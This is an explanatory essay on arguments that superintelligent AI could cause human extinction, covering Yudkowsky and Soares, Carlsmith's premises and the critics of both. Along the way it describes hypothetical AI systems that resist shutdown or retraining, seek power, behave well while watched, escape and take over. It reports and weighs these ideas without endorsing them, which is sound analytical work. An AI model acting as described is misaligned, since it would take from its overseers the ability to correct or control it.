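# Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and what it means to call the present a tipping point

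## What the extinction claim says and where it came from

Many people who research and build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill every human being. Others in the field think this very unlikely. The claim long predates the chatbots that made it famous. Alan Turing wrote about machines taking control in 1951, and by 1993 a mathematician who also wrote science fiction had named human extinction as a possible result. People have since used the claim to mean several things, so this section starts by defining the terms.

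### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of every human. A plague that killed 99% of people would still leave some 80 million alive, about the population of Germany. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction needs its own argument. Humans live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, so a financial collapse, a regional war, or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill them all. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody manages to intervene and why no group survives and adapts.

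Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides the outcomes into extinction and two that leave people alive: the permanent collapse of civilization, and an intact civilization locked into a terrible form.

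They are grouped together because, on this view, the worst part of the loss is the future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of that whole future.

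Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, so humans evolving into another species would not count as a catastrophe. Taken literally, the definition might also mean that "humanity" would not be extinct if machines killed everyone and then flourished. A newspaper reader would take "extinction" to mean simply that everyone dies.

Disempowerment is a state in which humans survive but can no longer steer their collective future. It might happen without any disaster, through a long series of decisions to let machines handle things, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that people could stay alive and even prosperous throughout. If the loss of control is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

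These are easily confused. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected machines to run the world permanently, but nobody to die, would have had to give a high number. Another question offered "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as the worst of several outcomes. Neither question asked about extinction on its own. The Independent nevertheless ran the headline *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. The article mentioned "other extremely bad outcomes", but a reader who saw only the headline would take the 5% as the chance that everyone dies, when it also covers outcomes in which people survive without power.

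### Superintelligence, alignment and P(doom)

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every human. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build one. The definition does not require consciousness or feelings about humans.

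Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend, though those intentions can differ. Burden calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that standard, an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it can do so without hating anyone.

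P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. It began as a wry joke, but people now quote it as if it were a measurement, even though "doom" has no agreed definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces P(doom) as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction, but a footnote quotes a definition that covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of a book on the subject, includes extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes".

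Estimates of extinction risk also depend on the period they cover. One version of the survey question above covered the next 100 years, while another set no time limit. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, whose argument comes up next, use a span of a few thousand years. Some people also assume that somebody builds superintelligence, while others account for the chance that nobody does. So people may give different figures, such as 10% and 50%, while agreeing about everything that matters, or give the same figure while disagreeing about something that does.

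### The two premises

Most versions of the extinction claim share a skeleton, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, state in two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. Writing them down helps because people arguing aloud tend to skip steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke the reasoning of AI optimists and pessimists into premises and found that the arguments for 76% of their conclusions relied on at least one unspoken premise.

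Every argument in the dispute supports or attacks one of the two premises. Evidence that AI is improving quickly supports the premise that it will become extremely powerful, and doubts about whether machines can keep improving themselves count against it. Arguments about what goals an AI would have, or whether people could catch and stop a dangerous one, bear on the premise that a powerful AI would destroy humanity.

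Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive, and they find four main ways. In the first two, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become that powerful, but either its goals keep it from destroying humanity or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Cappelen and his colleagues compare these to four stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster happens only if it gets through a hole in every slice.

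They use the cheese picture to shift the burden of proof. Critics call stories of destruction speculative, and the three philosophers reply that stories of survival are speculative too. That seems fair, but the picture also gives some reason for comfort. If each slice failed half the time, independently of the others, disaster would get through all four only one time in sixteen. It is hard to know whether the failures are independent. A race between companies, for example, could both undermine a ban and rush the work on detecting dangerous systems.

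By "extremely powerful," Cappelen and colleagues mean having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. The first premise therefore covers whether an AI could kill everyone, and the second covers only whether it would. They define "destroy humanity" to include literal extinction, near-extinction, and a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, so an argument could establish their conclusion without establishing that everyone dies. They exclude a loss of political control that still lets people run their own private lives. They add that the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability.

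### How the claim developed

In 1951, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and thought that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (reproduced in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

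Good's 1965 paper opens by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which is not a prediction of doom. Gizmodo includes this line, but most people who quote Good leave it out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, took the proviso more seriously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The paper forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and Vinge would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period with four years left. "The physical extinction of the human race is one possibility," Vinge wrote, adding that it might not be the scariest.

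Vinge also doubted that anyone could prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures somebody else gets there first. He thought locking the machine up wouldn't help either, because a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly would surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

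The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the extinction warning to an earlier essay, which Vinge wrote in 1983. But the lines he quotes from it describe a world that passes "far beyond our understanding", not one in which everyone dies, so the 1993 paper is the better candidate for the origin.

For years afterwards this was a fringe interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the most pessimistic voices in the debate, founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the institute turned to the dangers only later. Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly by likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a simulation that somebody switches off. Bostrom imagined a machine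 that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden considers that scepticism perfectly reasonable for its time, because no formal framework or observations supported the ideas.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments together and reached a wide audience, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. It argued that even a machine without malice could cause human extinction, because humans are made of useful resources and depend on many more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes its conclusion that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". By then neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, had begun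 to improve quickly. Researchers gradually gained real systems to study alongside the imagined ones.

The claim became respectable in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies racing to build the technology. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the company heads signed, and other critics suspected a publicity exercise. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge that serious people shared the worry, and they succeeded. But the signers did not commit to a probability, a mechanism or a policy. Their names are good evidence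 that many experts thought the risk worth naming in public, though almost no evidence of how large it is.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares left much less room for interpretation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that "dies" in the book's title means that probably everyone on the planet "literally dies". He lists losing control over the future as a separate risk, a distinction the newspaper headline omitted.

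A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. The statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its web page. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said in Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

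The signatures don't show how many of those 71,390 people expect extinction. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms and national security before "even potential human extinction", so someone who expected AI to cause unemployment but not extinction could reasonably have signed. The extinction claim reached a far larger public in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about it.

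### Four positions

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the starkest position, that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die. They accept the second premise almost without reservation, so in their view the only safe course is not to build it.

A larger, less unified group thinks the risk is serious but uncertain. They treat both premises as open questions and think the chance that both are true is too high to ignore. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne belong to this group. They think an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the stories of survival to rule out any significant risk.

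Others worry about slow or human-driven routes to extinction, and think the usual picture of a single rogue machine turning on its makers is the wrong focus. On the slow route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, humans gradually lose control of one part of society after another, with no takeover at any point. On the human-driven route, people do the killing and AI makes it possible. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort imagined disasters by who intends the deaths: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. These disasters kill "all or almost all humans", so some stop short of extinction.

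Sceptics doubt the extinction claim for different reasons. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation asked five experts, and three said no. Klainerman disputes the first premise, arguing that no AI has shown the self-sustaining improvement that Good and Vinge imagined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out another sceptical argument, which disputes neither premise. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses, and those weaknesses are worth fixing anyway, so there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

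## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone by default

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for expecting extinction. Their claim depends on somebody building a superintelligence with present methods, and they don't say when that will happen. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* answers no, because Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the systems companies hope to build next.

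In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler explains Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence through a distinction they draw between hard calls and easy calls. He writes that nobody can predict how each molecule of an ice cube will move in a cup of water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the deaths an easy call, though they consider the date of superintelligence and the exact way it would kill people hard ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now heads, makes the same case online. MIRI's *The Problem* says its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% by default, meaning unless governments step in soon and aggressively.

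The argument has five steps, and they are not all the same kind of claim:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody chooses a system's goals directly. (A description of current practice.)
2. Training leaves a system with goals that match its developers' wishes only in the situations that training covered. (A prediction.)
3. A superintelligence with almost any such goal would have reason to protect itself and to gather resources and power. (Mostly a deduction.)
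4. It would use up what humans need, or remove them as a threat, and they would all die. (A prediction.)
5. Nobody could correct the mistake and try again. (A deduction if the AI would win, which is itself a prediction.)

### Training and the goals it leaves behind

Engineers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by arranging billions of numbers in repeating mathematical structures and running an algorithm that adjusts them over months as it processes trillions of words (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The finished numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't tell from its DNA how it will behave. Soares said in a 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence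 kill us all?*, that when an AI tries to escape in a laboratory test, there is no line of code "escape lab equals true" that somebody could set to false.

Few people dispute any of that, but the argument becomes more contentious when it turns to goals. Here, an AI has a goal if it keeps steering toward the same outcome when something gets in the way, whether or not it feels anything. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and changes its plan as soon as its opponent blocks it. Finishing a long, difficult task largely means getting past obstacles, so MIRI expects AI to become more like Stockfish as companies train it on longer tasks.

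This is in slight tension with another of MIRI's complaints, that today's training rewards separate bits of behaviour and doesn't produce an agent that consistently pursues one goal. More of the same training might then produce a superintelligence with a jumble of habits. MIRI thinks the long tasks will replace the jumble with consistent pursuit of a goal. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from the meaning of "goal".

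To explain why the AI's goals would be the wrong ones, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them healthy while such food was scarce. Then people invented junk food and birth control. Their desires had matched the "training target" of passing on genes only under the old conditions. Adler likes the book's example of ice cream. Someone who knew how evolution worked might have predicted a taste for fat and sugar, but would hardly have guessed that people would want them frozen.

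Soares described how the same thing could happen to a chatbot. In his example, developers reward the chatbot when users give its answers a thumbs up, and none of the users in training is losing touch with reality. Helping users and flattering them both earn the reward, so developers can't tell from the training data which one the chatbot is learning to do. The difference appears only later, when the chatbot talks to someone with a delusion and encourages the delusion.

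### Does the evolution analogy hold?

Kraus points out that no engineer could pause natural selection, check how humans were turning out, test them and adjust the process, as AI developers do with their models. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* suggests that dogs make a better comparison, because breeders chose which traits to favour, much as developers choose the training data and rewards. Dogs now respond to human faces with a surge of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay admits that even a superintelligent dog with these traits might not be safe, because it might replace its owners with better ones.

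Another critic, in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, argues that evolution partly succeeded, since people still have children and care about passing on their traits. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people care about love, family and children, but hardly anyone cares about genes as such. Both descriptions of humans seem right. An AI "partly aligned" in this way would keep some of what its developers wanted and drop the rest once it had better options, so people's survival would depend on which parts it kept.

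Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers, differs from natural selection, but they think the difference makes matters worse. They note in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, that natural selection had to store its results in a genome of about 750 megabytes. With so little space, the simplest way to make a creature that looked like a good friend was to make one that was a good friend. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that talks like a friend without being one. MIRI doesn't think inspection solves the problem either, because developers who reject every system whose thoughts look dangerous may end up with systems whose dangerous thoughts are harder to find.

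That reply also weakens the analogy, because the less gradient descent resembles natural selection, the less we can infer from human evolution about what gradient descent will produce. Human evolution does show that a process can select for one thing and produce a desire for another. But it is a single case, and a probability above 90% requires this to happen nearly every time.

Critics also point to the chatbots that people already use, which understand human wishes and mostly follow them. The essay on selective breeding notes that a dog's genome contains no concept of what humans want from a companion, whereas a language model can describe it in detail. Training can also connect such concepts to behaviour. For example, a model that recognises an irrational belief in a distressed user will often try to guide the person gently back to reality. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking,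 put a similar point to Soares, arguing that developers control GPT-5 far better than they controlled GPT-3, so surely they are on the right track.

Soares answered that two theories predict helpful chatbots equally well. One is that developers are succeeding in making AI care about the right things. The other is that the AI has odd drives that happen to coincide with the right things during training, just as ancient humans would have looked as if they were devoted to reproducing. He concluded that ordinary helpfulness isn't evidence for either theory over the other, and that people should look at cases where the theories make different predictions. His example was chatbots that feed a user's delusions even though they say, when asked, that such a person should get some sleep.

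But if those odd cases are evidence for odd drives, then a fall in the number of cases must be at least slight evidence against such drives. How strong that evidence is depends on how models behave in situations unlike their training, and researchers have found current models misbehaving in some of those situations.

### Orthogonality

In Bostrom's 2012 version of the orthogonality thesis, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reproduces, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis contradicts some people's expectation that the problem will solve itself because a truly intelligent machine would notice that a pointless goal is pointless.

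Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis on a page of the book's website called *Orthogonality*, using the example of tiny titanium cubes. Someone who desperately needed to sell these cubes to feed a family would work out how to make as many as possible, even if cubes were boring. So a mind can contain all the cleverness that cube-making requires. They then imagine a second mind with the same cleverness, whose calculations about cubes drive its actions directly, with no family or money involved. It would make cubes just as well, and getting smarter wouldn't give it a reason to stop. It would know which actions were good, so it could pass an ethics exam and probably beat most humans at it, but it wouldn't choose its actions on that basis.

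This is a deductive argument about which minds are possible. The word "almost" is necessary because a mind whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers would also dispute the argument because they think nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without feeling some motivation to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare morality to humour, arguing that an alien could learn to predict exactly which jokes people find funny without ever wanting to hear one.

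The thesis's conclusion is also modest. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, it asserts only that the space of possible designs includes AIs that make paperclips, and that it includes nice AIs too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI tend to go from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "an unfriendly AI is likely". Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this when they define the thesis, and say outright that it doesn't imply anything about how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. MIRI comes closer to it by arguing that most possible goals would be very bad for humans, so most of the "lottery tickets" lose. But a lottery is random, and developers are trying to select a good goal, so the comparison works only if training gives them very little control over the result. The evolution analogy was supposed to support that prediction.

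### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a superintelligence ends up with a goal nobody intended. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, most final goals, including many that sound harmless, would give it reason to seek the same few means, such as survival, resources and power.

An AI whose only goal was to transcribe as many old weather records as possible would have a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, even if it had no fear of death. At 10,000 pages a day, it would transcribe 3.65 million more pages if it ran for another year, and none if it were switched off tonight. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from retraining it to transcribe novels, because it would then transcribe fewer weather records. More computers would help it transcribe more, as would control over whoever allocates them, so it would have reasons to seek power as well as survival, even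 though its goal includes neither.

If the operators planned to replace this AI with a faster transcriber, it would have a reason to welcome being switched off. If its goal were to finish one box of records by Friday, it would have little reason to care what happened on Saturday. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended goals that nobody else is likely to pursue, and whether a superintelligence would have such goals again depends on its training. An AI might also have a reason to resist being switched off but not act on it. Most accountants have some reason to embezzle, since money helps with nearly everything, but most don't because they care about other things or expect to get caught. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to lack both restraints.

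Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, objects that intelligence does not come with a drive to dominate. He thinks people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that a machine without that history would not. This is a good objection to some arguments. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, discuss one from the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks that AI systems will undergo natural selection and so acquire instincts for dominance and self-preservation.

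Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on an AI having instincts. MIRI writes that an AI needs no human-like instinct for self-preservation, only a goal and enough ability to see what threatens it. The AI that transcribes weather records has no wish to dominate anyone, but it still has a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun's point therefore doesn't refute the deduction, though it does count against picturing a superintelligence as an ambitious person.

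### Why humans would die, and whether it might spare them

MIRI gives several reasons to think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe people out. Humans depend on air, water, sunlight and food, all of which contain matter or energy that the AI could use. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, and a rival like that could be a real threat. Even if the AI ignored people completely, its factories could multiply until their waste and heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without disliking it. (Whether an AI could overcome human resistance is a separate question.)

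MIRI argues that a superintelligent AI would not keep people around because they are useful. Economists have long observed that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker, but MIRI replies that people did not go on trading with horses after they invented the car. They turned the surplus horses into glue. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page from the book's website, argues that it would not help much if the AI valued something humans provide. An AI that loved symmetry, for example, could rearrange the atoms of human bodies, which are fairly symmetrical, into something more so. Farmers who mainly wanted eggs did keep chickens, but they kept them in miserable conditions and bred them into different birds.

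The most serious objection to this step is that an AI with even slight concern for humans could leave them the Earth and still have practically everything else. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a trivial amount for anything that can harvest a star.

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't preserve humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. People could keep forty-one stones in their houses with almost no effort, but they don't, and most don't spare the sugar that would feed the nearest anthill. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that asking a superintelligence for Earth's share of the sunlight is like asking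 Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse.

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption of complete indifference. He estimated that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against humans would outweigh the gain. People spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on the environment, on respecting gods they doubt exist, and on treating fictional characters well. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause was a war between AI systems in which each had to grab resources quickly.

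Soares replied that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *resembling* humans, in which case it might build improved copies and not keep the originals. He acknowledged that he hadn't thought about the question much and was not arguing with high confidence that humanity wouldn't get "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo".

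That is a significant concession from someone who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The stones and the anthill show that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare humans just because doing so took few resources, but Christiano had said that it would if it also had a very slight preference for sparing them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be complicated and strange, which gives more ways for such a preference to arise. They could fairly reply that a strange preference about humans might lead to something like the chicken farm.

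Another commenter on the essay roughly estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. That puts the chance of extinction after such a takeover at about one in three, and the commenter later decided it was lower still. Nobody can measure these odds, but they illustrate that a person can accept the rest of the argument and still doubt that everyone would die. If an AI took over and spared people, they would be permanently disempowered.

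### Only one try

Engineers usually make new technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this method stops working for superintelligence because of what they call "the gap between before and after". Before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, developers can study its mistakes. Once it could succeed if it tried, the safety methods they developed earlier have to work the first time. Adler compares this to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in advance. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed for that sort of reason, but its engineers could try again, which would be impossible if a superintelligence killed everyone.

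MIRI doubts that testing would solve this problem, because a clever AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak. Good behavior from a weak AI that knows it is being watched therefore wouldn't show whether it would abuse great power.

Part of this is close to true by definition, since nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone. The open question is how different the first dangerous system would be from the ones before it. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book, objects that if AI improves gradually, even fairly fast, humanity gets more than one shot. Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Earlier space missions would teach people a lot that was relevant, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it. Harms denies that the argument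 needs an intelligence explosion and grants that gradual progress would help. But he argues that a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed would give people practice on an easier problem.

Kraus doesn't see why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to defeat humanity. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may expect a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution, in which nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If AI improves without such a jump, each generation of safety methods only has to handle slightly more capable AIs than the last one did. That would make it easier to succeed on the single try, though success would still be necessary.

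Gradual progress would also give people more time to react, and Kraus thinks the book underrates this. The book tells a story about an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, before it takes over the world. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus finds this unrealistic even today, and more so in a world with AI as capable as Sable. That seems right, though people can test a system and still miss the flaw that matters.

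Researchers could also use AI to help solve alignment, which Kraus considers perhaps the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a less capable AI that would still have useful ideas and behave well enough not to kill anyone.

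The philosopher Will MacAskill made the same point in the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defenders of the book say that current safety work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that it is insufficient, once the work includes help from more capable AI and any extra time people manage to gain. The one-try argument shows why a mistake could not be corrected, but not that a mistake is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake is nearly certain, so they want an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely.

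## The argument as a chain of uncertain steps

A person can doubt that disaster is nearly certain and still find the risk alarming. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He still joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are high. With more than eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives on average.

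People who are this unsure often split the argument into steps, put a probability on each one, and multiply.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known attempt while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. His premises concern what will happen by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers should live to see whether they come true:

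1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans with a good grasp of what power would do for them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
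4. Some of the systems that people deploy will seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The table below shows the product of Carlsmith's numbers and the product of a higher set, included only as an illustration.

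| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Higher setting | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible | 65% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 81% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 21% | 70% | 57% |
| 4. Very harmful power-seeking | 65% | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 27% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 26% |

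No number went up by more than 30 percentage points, but the result is five times higher. Two people who disagree modestly about each line of this table could therefore reach very different final estimates.

Premise 3 makes the most difference. Raising it alone from 40% to 70% takes the result from 5% to 9%. Carlsmith's 40% reflects his view that an AI only has to be trustworthy in the situations it will actually meet. Developers can limit what it is able to do, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He considers pretending to be safe a fairly specific behaviour, because the AI would have to care about being deployed and the pretence would have to go unnoticed. MIRI, by contrast, expects any sufficiently clever AI with bad goals to behave well until it is powerful.

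Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 depends on how people would respond to a disaster. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but far from the end of human control. He thinks that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. But he also thinks these responses could fail, because AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the incidents, and careful developers might lose out to careless ones.

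Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the 5%. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

The first two premises look safer now than they did in 2021. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Other researchers expect slower progress, but not slow enough to matter much for a 2070 deadline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's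 median date for full automation is 2040. If the first two premises are certain and Carlsmith's other four numbers stay the same, the product is about 10%.

Carlsmith's argument ends with humans losing power, so none of these figures is the probability of extinction. He notes that an AI might kill people to gain power, but might also gain it largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. The argument therefore needs another step to reach extinction. If one AI takeover in three killed everyone, as the commenter on Soares's essay guessed, Carlsmith's original numbers would give a 1.8% chance of extinction, and the higher settings would give 9%.

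### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Anyone who puts 50% on each of six steps and multiplies them will get 1.6%, whatever the steps are about. Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reasoning makes likely things look unlikely, and calls it the multiple stage fallacy.

Part of the problem is that people forget to update their estimates for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win all the earlier ones.

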